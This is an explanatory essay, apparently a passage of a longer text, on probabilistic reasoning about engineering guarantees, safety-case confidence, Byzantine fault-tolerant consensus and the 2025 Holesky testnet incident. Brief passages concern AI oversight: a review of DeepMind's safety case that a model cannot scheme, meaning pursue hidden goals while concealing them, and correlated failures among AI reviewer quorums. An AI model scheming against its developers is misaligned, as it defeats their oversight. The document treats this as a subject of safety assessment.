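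Counting errors also works over long runs. A k-robust controller makes at most k errors per environment error, plus a constant c, so its average number of errors over N steps is at most k·N·e + c. The server averages about 32 overloaded seconds a year, so if it is 2-robust, it makes at most about 63 errors a year on average, plus c. This calculation doesn't require independence either. The expected number of errors is small even though an error-free year may be very unlikely.

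### When a premise fails and the conclusion survives

The bound N·e treats every failure of an assumption as a failure of the guarantee, although the server may still answer promptly. If the proof is correct, the exact figure is

U(guarantee) = P(assumption fails) × P(guarantee fails, given that the assumption fails)

If overloads occur on 8.6% of days and the server still meets the guarantee on nine out of ten of those days, the guarantee fails on 0.86% of days. The logical bound is ten times higher because we can't work out from logic alone how the server behaves under overload. Engineers have to estimate that from tests or past overloads, or prove a further guarantee that covers overloads.

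Wallmann and Kleiter give the range for a more general case in *Degradation in Probability Logic*. If a premise has probability α, and the conclusion has probability β when the premise is true, then the conclusion's probability lies between αβ and αβ + 1 − α. The width of this range, 1 − α, is the probability that the premise is false.

The range of probabilities a conclusion can have usually widens as the number of premises grows. If it relies on ten premises, each 90% probable, there may be no chance that all ten are true. The conclusion could then have any probability from 0 to 1. Wallmann and Kleiter conclude that probability logic is too weak to guide decisions without additional principles.

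### Doubting the argument itself

Besides doubting the premises, an expert may doubt the analysis that supports a claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, show how to combine doubt about the analysis with the failure rate it supports.

Their method applies to systems that act on demand, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Suppose an expert is confident, with probability 1 − x, that the system fails on at most a fraction y of demands. If the claim is wrong, the system might fail every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

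(1 − x)·y + x = x + y − xy

Doubt about a claimed failure rate counts just as much as the rate itself. If an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a failure probability of slightly more than 1 in 100. To bring that down to 1 in 1,000, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident in the same claim.

Engineers sometimes reason that strong evidence for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 makes it safe to treat 1 in 1000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues describe something close to this in the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence for the reactor's protection software justified a claim of 1 in 10,000. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler backup system. Regulators accepted 1 in 1000 for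 the software, and later testing supported that figure.

The formula's worst case is less severe once the system has run for a while without failing. For an expert who starts out 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0005, the worst case changes as follows.

| Demands without a failure | Highest probability of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
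| 1000 | 0.000504 |

One success shows that the system does not always fail, and further successes make other high failure rates less plausible. But the bound never falls below 0.0005, because the expert has expressed no opinion about lower rates. If the expert also sees a 50% chance that the system has no faults, the bound can fall to 0.00019 after 1000 demands. Formal verification is one reason to believe that a simple system may have no faults. These figures assume that the demands are typical of real use and that someone would notice every failure.

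Assuming that a system might always fail can also be too pessimistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, let the assessor set a less extreme worst case. Suppose an aircraft maker claims at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flights, and assessors have 99% confidence in the claim. If the claim is wrong, they believe the rate is still no worse than 1 in 1000. The risk on the next flight is then at most

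0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is ten thousand times the claimed rate. Improving the claim to one failure in a trillion flights would barely lower the bound, but halving the doubt would halve it. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that the expensive analyses behind such claims are often wrong.

### Should safety cases contain probabilities?

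A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Some engineers want to assign a probability to each assumption and piece of evidence, then calculate how much confidence the whole argument justifies. Others think the result would be misleading.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, support using numbers but give one historical example for it and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure; a number would have been clearer. But before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

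Sceptics object mainly to the lack of evidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

The calculations also tend to give very low confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried two methods on part of a safety case about the use of AI in cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It depended on seven components, which they gave illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the minimum confidence guaranteed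 by the sum theorem was zero. Multiplying the probabilities, which assumes independence, gave 17%. To reach 95% by either method, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high probabilities for claims about future attacks. They also question independence, since the same team and budget might support both attack detection and the shutdown. A more thorough safety case can even score lower, because each additional claim adds some doubt.

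Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both methods but no longer do so for general use. They object that the calculated confidence in the main claim is always very low and hardly depends on the argument's structure. Their new method considers why a step has several supporting claims. For example, testing a program and analysing its code may address the same concern in different ways, and together they may justify more confidence than either alone. Adding up doubts treats both as essential, so it misses this benefit. Bloomfield and Rushby assign probabilities only after reviewers have checked the argument's logic and dealt with objections to it. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they had already argued that no single measurement can capture confidence.

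Another objection is the work involved. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that three more elaborate methods would take 13, 14 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence. These estimates assume an average of five minutes to judge a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how to combine beliefs, so real projects could take much longer. Still, even several times 26 hours seems reasonable for a system that could kill people. A more serious problem is that the resulting number may not mean anything.

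Probabilities may be easier to defend as a way to decide what to investigate next. In the cyberattack example, Barrett and colleagues considered two doubts: whether monitoring would detect a new attack in time, and whether staff would follow the shutdown procedure under pressure. With their illustrative numbers, resolving the doubt about monitoring would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, compared with 20% for the doubt about staff. The developer could reasonably start with monitoring even if none of these percentages is accurate.

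*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model lacks the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue goals of its own while hiding them from its developers. Google DeepMind had not analysed how critical each claim in the argument was or how much confidence each one needed. The reviewers recommend asking developers how confident they are in the main claim, or at least which parts of the argument they consider weakest. Ideally, reviewers should form their own view of the weakest parts before they read the developer's answer.

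## Why do distributed systems promise everything up to a fault count and nothing beyond it?

Cloud databases and blockchains run the same service on several computers, called replicas, so that it keeps working when some of them fail. The replicas start in the same state and carry out the same requests in the same order, so they should all give the same answers. The hard part is agreeing on the order, which replicas do using a consensus protocol. The guarantees of these protocols are proved on the assumption that at most f replicas are faulty. *Brief Announcement* (Hirt, Kastrati and Liu-Zhang, 2020) describes most of these guarantees as all-or-nothing. They are threshold guarantees, which hold in full up to f faults and not at all beyond that.

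The proofs distinguish two kinds of fault. A replica with a crash fault stops, while one with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different replicas. Byzantine faults can come from a bug, bad hardware or an attacker.

### Counting votes

Replicas decide on a value when a quorum of q out of n replicas votes for it. An honest replica never votes for two conflicting values. Any two quorums have 2q members in total, but there are only n replicas, so at least 2q − n replicas belong to both.

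If replicas can only crash, two quorums need to share only one replica to prevent conflicting decisions, because a crashed replica doesn't vote twice. With n = 2f + 1 replicas and quorums of size q = f + 1, any two quorums share at least one.

A Byzantine replica can vote for both values, so the overlap must contain more than f replicas. With n = 3f + 1 and q = 2f + 1, it contains at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

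At most f of these are faulty, so at least one is honest, and it can't have voted for both values.

A system with 3f or fewer replicas wouldn't work. With n replicas, the protocol can't wait for more than n − f votes, because f faulty replicas might never answer. Two sets of n − f voters may share only n − 2f replicas, and this overlap is certain to include a correct replica only if n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gives essentially this argument for its protocol, PBFT.

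For f = 1 there are four replicas, A, B, C and D, and a decision needs three votes. If D is a traitor, it can vote for both X and Y. For some replicas to decide X and others Y would take six votes, but A, B and C cast one vote each and D casts two, which makes five.

If C is a traitor too, C and D can each vote twice, for a total of six votes. A, C and D vote for X, while B, C and D vote for Y. As long as messages between A and B are slow, A can decide X and B can decide Y. If X and Y are payments that spend the same money, both can go through.

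The guarantee disappears all at once because f + 1 traitors can fill the whole overlap between two quorums. With 100 replicas and quorums of 67, two quorums may share only 34 replicas. Agreement is therefore certain with 33 traitors, but 34 can split the honest replicas into two groups with different histories. The split also requires suitable message delays, so it may not happen, but the proof no longer rules it out.

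### Why no cleverer protocol escapes

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that if faulty replicas can falsify the messages they pass on, no protocol can do better, however many rounds it runs. According to Microsoft's page on the paper, people had generally assumed until then that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, any one of whom may be a traitor. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the order was "retreat". Lieutenant 1 can't tell who is lying. If the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 must attack, so the only safe rule is to obey the commander. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey too. A traitorous commander can then make one lieutenant attack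 and the other retreat.

The result extends to larger groups. If 3m generals could cope with m traitors, three generals could each simulate a third of the group and solve the problem themselves, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also considered an easier goal, in which loyal generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, but approximate agreement doesn't let a system tolerate any more traitors.

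Changing the assumptions can change the limit. If nobody can forge a signed message and messages arrive within a known time, the generals can cope with any number of traitors. But Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) showed in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* that if messages can be late for an unknown period, a protocol needs 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f Byzantine faults, with or without signatures, and 2f + 1 to tolerate f crashes. PBFT is meant for networks like the internet, where such delays happen.

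The worst case also depends on an adversary who controls the order in which messages arrive. This adversary can keep two groups of honest replicas apart while the faulty replicas tell each group something different. Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues (2025) replaced the adversary with random delivery in *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model*, so that honest replicas almost certainly hear from each other. With high probability, 2f + 1 replicas can then reach agreement, or even f + 2 under a weaker requirement on which value they choose. They don't argue that real networks behave this way. A designer who relied on their result would need fewer replicas but would have to trust the network to deliver messages randomly.

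### Agreement and progress have separate limits

A system fails on safety when it makes conflicting decisions, and on liveness when it stops deciding. These failures can happen at different fault counts. Agreement holds with up to 2q − n − 1 traitors. Progress requires q working replicas, so it can continue with at most n − q faults. For simple voting among seven replicas, the limits are as follows.

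| Votes needed | Traitors that agreement survives | Faults that progress survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |

Each additional vote required for a decision lets the system preserve agreement with two more Byzantine nodes, but it can keep making progress with one fewer faulty node. The usual requirement of five votes makes these limits equal, so a single number, f, can describe both. A payment system's designers might reasonably require six, since a pause usually costs less than letting the same money be spent twice.

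Hirt and colleagues proved a matching limit for reliable broadcast, in which one sender distributes a message to n recipients. They set separate fault limits for consistency (no two honest recipients accept different messages), validity (they accept what an honest sender sent) and termination. Without signatures or timing assumptions, a protocol exists exactly when

max(consistency limit, validity limit) + 2 × (termination limit) < n

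Every row of the table meets this bound exactly, with a total of 6 for seven replicas. Consensus also requires that twice the validity limit plus the termination limit be below n. Validity means that if all honest replicas start with the same value, they decide on it. So with seven replicas and a termination limit of 1, consistency can survive four traitors but validity only two.

### How likely is one fault too many?

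A system that tolerates f faults still has some chance of suffering f + 1. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) argue that the fault threshold obscures this probability and that protocol guarantees should include it, much as storage services advertise 99.9% availability.

In their model, each node fails with a fixed probability, independently of the others. They list every combination of working and failed nodes and add up the probabilities of those that leave the protocol safe and live. They apply this to PBFT and to Raft, a popular protocol for crash faults. The results below assume that each node has a 1% probability of failure.

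| Protocol | Nodes | Votes needed | Safe | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raft | 3 | 2 | always, if nodes only crash | 99.97% |
| PBFT | 4 | 3 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| PBFT | 5 | 4 | 99.999% | 99.90% |
| PBFT | 7 | 5 | 99.997% | 99.997% |

Frank and colleagues describe three-node Raft as "only 99.97% safe and live". Their safety conditions for Raft don't depend on the number of failures, so the remaining 0.03% is the chance that it stops. For four-node PBFT the figure is 99.94%, and the remaining 0.06% is the chance of two or more failures, which could cause conflicting decisions if the failed nodes are Byzantine. The model pessimistically treats every PBFT failure as Byzantine. Frank and colleagues report that processors that silently compute wrong results are far rarer at Google than ordinary server failures, at roughly 0.01% compared with 4% a year.

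Frank and colleagues find that adding a fifth node to a four-node PBFT system makes a safety failure 42 to 60 times less likely, but a loss of liveness 1.67 times as likely. Five nodes are even safer than seven, which cost 40% more. By the usual count, four and five nodes both tolerate one fault, and Castro and Liskov wrote that replicas beyond 3f + 1 slow the system down without making it more resilient.

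With five nodes and a quorum of four, agreement survives two traitors and progress survives one fault. Using a single number f to describe both hides the benefit of the fifth node. That benefit also requires raising the quorum from three to four. If decisions still needed only three votes, two quorums might share just one node, and a traitor there could lead the two quorums to different decisions.

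Failure probabilities do help in comparing what clusters cost. Nine Raft nodes that each have an 8% chance of failing are as reliable as three that each have a 1% chance. If the less reliable machines cost a tenth as much each, the nine-node cluster costs about a third as much as the three-node one.

Frank and colleagues also consider a cluster of 100 nodes that stores each record on ten of them. Each node has a 10% chance of failing, so there is about a 50% chance that at least ten fail, which a threshold analysis would treat as a possible loss of data. But the cluster loses its latest record only if all ten nodes that hold it fail, and the probability of that is one in ten billion.

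*QScale* (2025) goes further and builds this kind of probability into the protocol. Its figures for 1000 nodes use quorums of roughly 60 to 160, far too small to guarantee that any two share an honest member. Safety degrades gradually instead of ending at a fixed fault count. The chance of conflicting decisions rises as the faulty share grows from 10% to 30%, and falls if users wait for more confirmations.

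### When faults come together

Like the figures for the drone with spare sensors, these depend heavily on independent failures. Suppose each PBFT node still has a 1% chance of failing, but a tenth of that chance comes from a shared cause, such as a bad software update, that makes every node fail at once. The chance of a safety failure is then about 0.15% with four nodes and 0.10% with five. Adding the fifth node now reduces that chance by a factor of only about 1.5, instead of 60.

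Frank and colleagues acknowledge that real faults cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities, and they call modelling this an open challenge. They also don't account for the replacement of failed nodes, so their 99.97% figure for Raft is not a forecast of its availability over a year.

Castro and Liskov also assumed that replicas fail independently, and listed what would make that realistic under attack. Each replica should run different software on a different operating system, with its own administrator and root password. Even separately written software can share a mistake. In February 2025, Holesky, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain, received an invalid block after an upgrade. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* explains that three separately developed programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted the block because of the same misconfigured contract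 address. An Ethereum developer quoted in The Defiant's *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade Crashes Holesky Testnet* said that most nodes were on the wrong chain.

Quorums of AI models face the same problem. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers, two of whom must agree. A fault in a shared observation raised the quorum's failure rate from 0.4% to 99.6%, and a shared error in reasoning raised it from 1.3% to 94%. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that models from the same family can fail identically because of a common bias in their training data, and that even different families may share some sources.

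Attackers are an even harder case, because they choose which machines fail. The one-in-ten-billion figure no longer applies if someone can find out which ten nodes hold a record and attack those. The threshold proof covers every possible choice of f replicas, including an attacker's. I would therefore keep the threshold as the guarantee and use probabilities to choose f, with an explicit allowance for failures that share a cause.

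### Honest replicas that forget

The counting argument also depends on honest replicas keeping records of their votes. Mallick and Chebolu (2026), in *When Can Stateless Recovery Defeat Byzantine Quorum Safety?*, study replicas that lose these records in a crash but restart with the same identities and signing keys. Such a replica can follow the protocol before and after the crash and still sign two conflicting votes.

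A single replica that loses its record of a vote can be enough to split the four-replica system, even though D is the only traitor. Suppose A, C and D vote for X, and their three signed votes form a certificate, which proves a decision. C then crashes, restarts with no record of its vote, and receives a proposal for Y. It votes for Y along with B and D, which creates a second certificate. If the network delivers the first certificate only to A and the second only to B, A decides X and B decides Y.

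In general, if b replicas are Byzantine and c honest ones have lost their records, two conflicting certificates can form only if

b + c ≥ 2q − n

For the standard sizes, the right-hand side is f + 1. A conflict can therefore occur with f traitors and one honest replica that has lost its records, although the usual fault count is still within its limit. With fewer traitors, the system can tolerate some lost records. Even with no traitors, the bound can't rule out a conflict once f + 1 honest replicas have lost their records, which a single power cut might cause.

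The remedy is for each replica, before releasing its signature, to write its vote to storage that survives a crash, and to refuse to sign any later vote that conflicts with that record. If the replica crashes while writing, no one has received its vote yet, whereas if it sent the vote first and crashed before writing, it could restart with no record of a vote that others already hold. With durable records, the f + 1 replicas in the overlap again include an honest one that won't sign both values, so conflicting certificates can't form.

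The record must also survive recovery. Restoring a replica from last night's backup can erase today's votes, and two copies of a replica running with the same key must share one record. If the storage isn't trustworthy, the operator can count every restarted replica that may have lost its record as faulty and keep b + c at or below f.

Mallick and Chebolu's result covers protocols in which one round of votes settles a decision. PBFT has several rounds with further checks, so the same loss of memory would not necessarily lead its replicas to conflicting decisions. But its designers already required replicas to preserve their voting state across a planned restart.

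Durable records can also make it hard for honest replicas to correct a mistake. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that replicas that had voted for the invalid chain on Holesky risked penalties if they switched to the valid one, because their new votes would have conflicted with their old ones. The recovery steps in EtherWorld's *Holesky Testnet Incident Postmortem Report* included deleting the databases that stop replicas from casting conflicting votes.

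## What can still be promised after too many components have failed?

With two Byzantine replicas among four, the proof of agreement no longer applies, and the two correct replicas can decide different values. Designers can still limit how far the correct replicas diverge, make sure that the Byzantine ones leave evidence, or restore agreement afterwards. Each of these weaker guarantees also holds only up to some number of faults, and most need extra assumptions.

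### Limiting the damage

BFT2F, which Jinyuan Li and David Mazières published in 2007, extends PBFT to cover up to 2f faults. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) summarises its guarantees. With at most f faults, it matches PBFT. With f + 1 to 2f faults, traitors still can't invent client requests, and certain kinds of conflict remain impossible. Each request carries a digest of the history its client last saw, so traitors who show two clients different histories can't keep mixing those histories unnoticed. The limit of 2f makes sense because a quorum has 2f + 1 members, so every quorum still contains an honest replica.

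Flexible BFT (2019) lets each client choose how many votes to wait for, while the replicas vote in the same way for everyone. Among 100 replicas, 34 malicious replicas can mislead two clients who each wait for 67 votes, but it takes 60 if both clients wait for 80. A seller could accept payment for a coffee after 67 votes and wait for 80 before handing over a car.

The cautious client gets no answer if 21 replicas stay silent, so waiting for more votes works best against "alive-but-corrupt" replicas, which attack agreement but otherwise keep the system running. Gong, Camilo and colleagues (2025), in *Recover from Excessive Faults in Partially-Synchronous BFT SMR*, think this is a reasonable model of traitors in a payment system, who can earn fees or spend money twice only while the system runs. Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino (2026), in *Orcaella*, also let clients choose between a decision rule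 that takes two message delays and a more resilient one that takes four.

### Proof of guilt

The overlap that lets traitors break agreement also identifies them. In the four-replica example, anyone who sees the certificates for X and Y knows that C and D signed both, which no honest replica does. In general, the overlap has at least f + 1 members, so a conflict produces evidence against more than a third of the replicas, a property called accountable safety.

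Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden define a proof of guilt as a set of messages that could not exist if the accused replica had followed the protocol. Such proofs depend on unforgeable signatures. They also depend on durable voting records, because an honest replica that loses its records can sign messages that form a proof of guilt against it.

Protocols with several rounds of voting need more careful detection of traitors, because an honest replica may legitimately change its vote between rounds. Gong and colleagues warn that an existing detection method may misidentify honest replicas as traitors once traitors exceed two-thirds, since that many traitors can fabricate a history. They instead require each message to identify the messages that led to it. Their method never misidentifies an honest replica, and if agreement breaks, it can identify at least f + 1 traitors, even when all but two replicas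 are traitors.

Traitors who stop the system by staying silent are harder to convict, because they sign nothing that could be used as evidence and their silence can look like a slow network. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies traitors who withhold messages from some honest replicas and behave normally towards the rest. If D sends nothing to A, A can complain, but the other replicas can't tell whether D is silent or A is lying. Up to f complaints could all come from traitors, so no protocol can convict a replica that is silent towards only f others.

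In Vigil, every replica publishes a signed list of the votes it received. The others check these lists by challenging replicas to produce votes they claim to have, and then forward any missing votes. Convicting a replica requires accusations from more than half of all replicas. In one configuration with 31 replicas, a traitor can ignore 10 honest replicas without being convicted, but is convicted if it ignores 11. Requiring a majority protects honest replicas from being convicted when the network is unreliable. When 2% of messages were lost, requiring only f + 1 accusations would have convicted 91.2% of honest replicas, compared with 0.002% when requiring a majority.

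Identifying a silent replica still requires some knowledge of message delays. If messages can be late for an unknown period, nobody can safely conclude that a replica is silent rather than that its messages are late. Cheng and colleagues' method can produce evidence that convinces outsiders only if the network is slow less than half the time.

### Removing the traitors and starting again

A proof of guilt doesn't repair the system, because honest replicas may hold different evidence and different histories. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden add a recovery procedure that gets honest replicas to agree on both. It works with any accountable protocol that meets the usual fault limits.

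The ordinary protocol relies on a short bound on message delay, perhaps a few hundred milliseconds, which may fail for an unknown period. Recovery relies on a much longer bound, Δ*, which must hold around the time of an attack and can allow for communication outside the normal network. If Δ* fails too, the system keeps its usual guarantees when fewer than a third of its components are traitors, but loses the additional ones.

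Recovery from a conflict proceeds as follows:

1. An honest replica that sees two conflicting certificates stops the protocol, forwards the evidence and sends everyone its log, the list of transactions it has accepted.
2. The certificates prove at least a third of the replicas guilty. If traitors made up less than two-thirds of the original group, they make up less than half of those that remain.
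3. An honest majority is enough for agreement when messages arrive within a known time. The remaining replicas take turns as leader, and each leader proposes which replicas to expel and which log to continue from. That log must be the longest one that more than half of the remaining replicas' logs extend.
4. Once a majority confirms a proposal, the original protocol restarts without the expelled replicas.

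If Δ* is one minute, this takes at most 10 minutes when the first leader is honest. Every dishonest leader before the first honest one adds 8 minutes.

Recovery can cancel only transactions that a replica accepted within the last 2Δ*. Suppose A accepts a payment at noon and Δ* is one minute. A's evidence reaches every honest replica by 12:01. If one of them has already seen a conflict, its warning reaches A by 12:02. If no warning arrives by then, every honest replica has accepted the payment, so the log chosen in any later recovery must include it and the seller can safely ship the goods.

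Each recovery also makes the next attack harder. Among 90 replicas, 30 traitors can cause a first conflict, which exposes at least 30 of them. Sixty replicas remain, and a second conflict needs 20 more traitors, for a total of 50. That leaves 40 replicas, and a third conflict would need 14 more traitors, for a total of 64, which exceeds the two-thirds limit of 60.

| Traitors among 90 replicas | Conflicts they can cause |
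|---|---|
| up to 29 | none |
| 30 to 49 | at most one |
| 50 to 59 | at most two |
| 60 or more | no limit on how much history they can undo |

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that no protocol can improve on these fractions without giving up some ability to make progress. If two-thirds or more of the replicas are traitors, no protocol can limit the rollback, even if every message arrives on time. They also prove that the rollback must grow in proportion to Δ*. If delays have no known bound, two groups of honest replicas can build separate histories for any length of time before they discover the conflict.

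### Recovery without a vote

Gong and colleagues let replicas recover without voting on how to do it, and they don't assume a known bound on delays during an attack. An honest replica that discovers a conflicting chain downloads it and applies a fixed rule to choose between the two. It first prefers a chain whose disputed part contains a "strongly committed" block. If that doesn't settle the choice, it picks the chain that has recorded more traitors. It breaks any remaining tie by which branch diverged earlier and, if necessary, by comparing block hashes. Since all honest replicas use the same rule, they eventually settle on the same chain and expel the same traitors.

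A strong commit needs more votes than an ordinary one. Each vote must also include the last height at which the voter supported a conflicting block, so an honest replica can endorse only one block at each height. With 19 replicas and up to 12 traitors, two conflicting blocks can get at most 7 + 2 × 12 = 31 endorsements in total. Each block needs 17 for a strong commit, so they can't both be strongly committed.

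This keeps strongly committed blocks consistent as long as traitors make up less than two-thirds of the replicas. But the example has only 7 honest replicas, so before any expulsions at least 10 of the 17 endorsements must come from traitors. Progress is therefore guaranteed only if the traitors are alive-but-corrupt. Blocks with only an ordinary commit can still be cancelled, however old they are.

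Gong and colleagues added recovery to HotStuff, a widely used consensus protocol, and ran it on servers in five regions. With no faults, adding recovery raised latency by 12.87% for 7 replicas and 8.85% for 30. Throughput was unchanged for 7 replicas and fell by 4.3% for 30.

Another test used 19 replicas, 12 of them traitors. The honest replicas needed two recoveries, which is consistent with the previous table for a traitor share between five-ninths and two-thirds. Average latency for two of the honest replicas fell from 7.07 and 8.05 seconds before recovery to about 0.77 seconds afterwards. Much of that improvement came from reconnecting honest replicas that the experiment had deliberately kept apart. The prototype chose between chains by comparing hashes alone, so the experiment did not test the full selection rule.

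### Returning from any state

Both recovery methods treat a faulty replica as permanently malicious. Edsger Dijkstra's *self-stabilization*, introduced in 1974, suits components that fail temporarily. A self-stabilizing system eventually returns to correct behaviour from any state, including one that no correct run could have produced.

For example, suppose three machines in a ring must take turns, and each stores a number from 0 to 3. Machine 1 has the turn if its number equals machine 3's, and it then adds 1 (or goes from 3 back to 0). Machine 2 or 3 has the turn if its number differs from the previous machine's, and it then copies that number. From 2, 2, 2 the ring moves to 3, 2, 2, then 3, 3, 2, then 3, 3, 3, and exactly one machine has the turn each time. If a fault changes the numbers to 2, 0, 2, all three machines have the turn. If machine 2 moves next, it copies machine 1's 2, and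 only machine 1 then has the turn. Dijkstra proved that such a ring recovers from every starting state, whichever machine moves first.

Self-stabilisation allows the original fault to affect any number of machines, but it requires faults to stop or stay within a limit afterwards. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (Dolev, Hendin and colleagues, 2025) combines this guarantee with Byzantine fault tolerance. The system it describes recovers from any state with fewer than a third of its replicas permanently Byzantine, even if temporary faults keep corrupting almost another sixth in every round. It assumes that all replicas work in synchronised rounds and that every message arrives before the next round.

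Self-stabilization doesn't restrict what a system does before it recovers, and it doesn't require the system to preserve its earlier data. A payment system could return to a state in which every replica agrees on the balances but last week's payments are missing.

### How Holesky lost finality

Holesky, the Ethereum test network that received an invalid block in February 2025, had a version of accountable safety. Its voters, called validators, put down deposits known as stake, and a vote's weight depends on the stake behind it. *ACDC #152 summary*, a record of a developers' call, reports that the network earlier had about 1.8 million validators.

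Validators vote once per 6.4-minute epoch. Each vote links a source checkpoint to a later target checkpoint. A target becomes *justified* when validators with two-thirds of the stake vote for it from a justified source. A justified checkpoint normally becomes *finalized* when validators justify the next checkpoint on top of it. Software may still abandon a justified checkpoint, but it treats a finalized one as permanent.

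Two rules make conflicting votes punishable. A validator may not vote for two different targets in the same epoch, and may not cast a vote whose source and target enclose those of another of its votes. The network "slashes" offenders, which means that it takes part of their stake and ejects them. Two conflicting finalized checkpoints would prove that validators with at least a third of the stake had broken one of these rules. (Seri-Levi gives the share as two-thirds, but two majorities of two-thirds need only overlap by one-third.)

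On 24 February 2025, at 21:55 UTC, the Pectra upgrade took effect on Holesky. Each validator relies on an execution client, a program that checks transactions. Three of the five clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had a misconfigured address for the contract that handles new deposits. *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025) reports that some of the three used the main network's address and others had none set. The other two clients, Erigon and Reth, rejected an invalid block.

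ChainSafe reports that by 22:44, 65% of the stake had voted for the invalid chain. ChainSafe's validators, with about 6% of the stake, had been offline because of an unrelated bug, and their absence may have kept the invalid chain from being finalized. ChainSafe rushed to bring them back to help finalize the upgrade, but they also voted for the invalid chain, which then had 71% and became justified. At 23:24 ChainSafe shut its validators down again to stop the invalid chain from being finalized. The developers of another client, Lighthouse, had already done the same.

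### Why honest validators couldn't return

Developers quickly fixed the address, but many validators could not vote on the valid chain without breaking a rule. Suppose checkpoint 10 is the last justified checkpoint that both chains share. The invalid chain justifies checkpoint 11, and a validator on that chain votes from 11 to 12. To return to the valid chain, it must vote from checkpoint 10 to a later one, such as 50. This vote encloses the earlier one, so the network can slash the validator.

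Waiting alone doesn't help, because a vote from 10 to 500 also encloses the earlier vote. The validator can return safely only after the valid chain has justified a newer checkpoint to use as a source, which requires two-thirds of the stake. On Holesky, too many of the voters needed for this were in the same position, so slashing protection, the software that blocks conflicting votes, kept them from returning.

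The network also penalizes validators for staying away. After four epochs without finality, it starts an "inactivity leak", which takes increasing amounts of stake from absent validators and eventually ejects them. An honest operator who had voted for the invalid chain therefore faced a penalty whether they returned or stayed away.

Even repaired software had trouble finding the valid chain. Seri-Levi explains that Lighthouse ignored any block that did not descend from the latest justified checkpoint, which was now on the invalid chain. Its developers had to add an option to explicitly reject the invalid block. Without finality, programs also couldn't discard old data. Lighthouse's disk use grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte, and Beiko and Havel mention one machine that used over 300 gigabytes of memory.

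### Two weeks of recovery

On 26 February, the valid chain was getting only 4 to 8 of the 32 blocks expected per epoch, according to *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes*. A day later, the chain had only about 10% of the stake, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025). The developers then agreed to try a mass slashing. Operators would turn off slashing protection at the same time, vote for the valid chain and accept the penalty, hoping that enough of them would vote together to finalize the chain.

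One participant objected that stakers on the main network, where the money is real, would never accept such a plan. EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025) told operators on 27 February not to remove slashing protection, but the next day told them to remove it.

The attempt failed because too few validators took part. Blockworks' *Ethereum devs push to save Holesky testnet* later put participation at 53%, still short of two-thirds. Developers kept improving the software and helping operators join the valid chain, which finalized on 10 March at 19:21 UTC, two weeks after the upgrade.

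Much of the damage remained. ethPandaOps' *Holesky path forward* estimated that about a million validators had been slashed or had left. The network lets only 8 validators leave per epoch, so a million departures take about 18 months. Beiko and Havel give the same figure, while ethPandaOps expected the queue to clear by June 2026. Until the queue cleared, nobody could properly test Pectra's new feature for merging validators, because a merge requires one of them to leave first. Developers created a replacement network, Hoodi, and shortened the support period for Holesky.

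### Honest operators with faulty software

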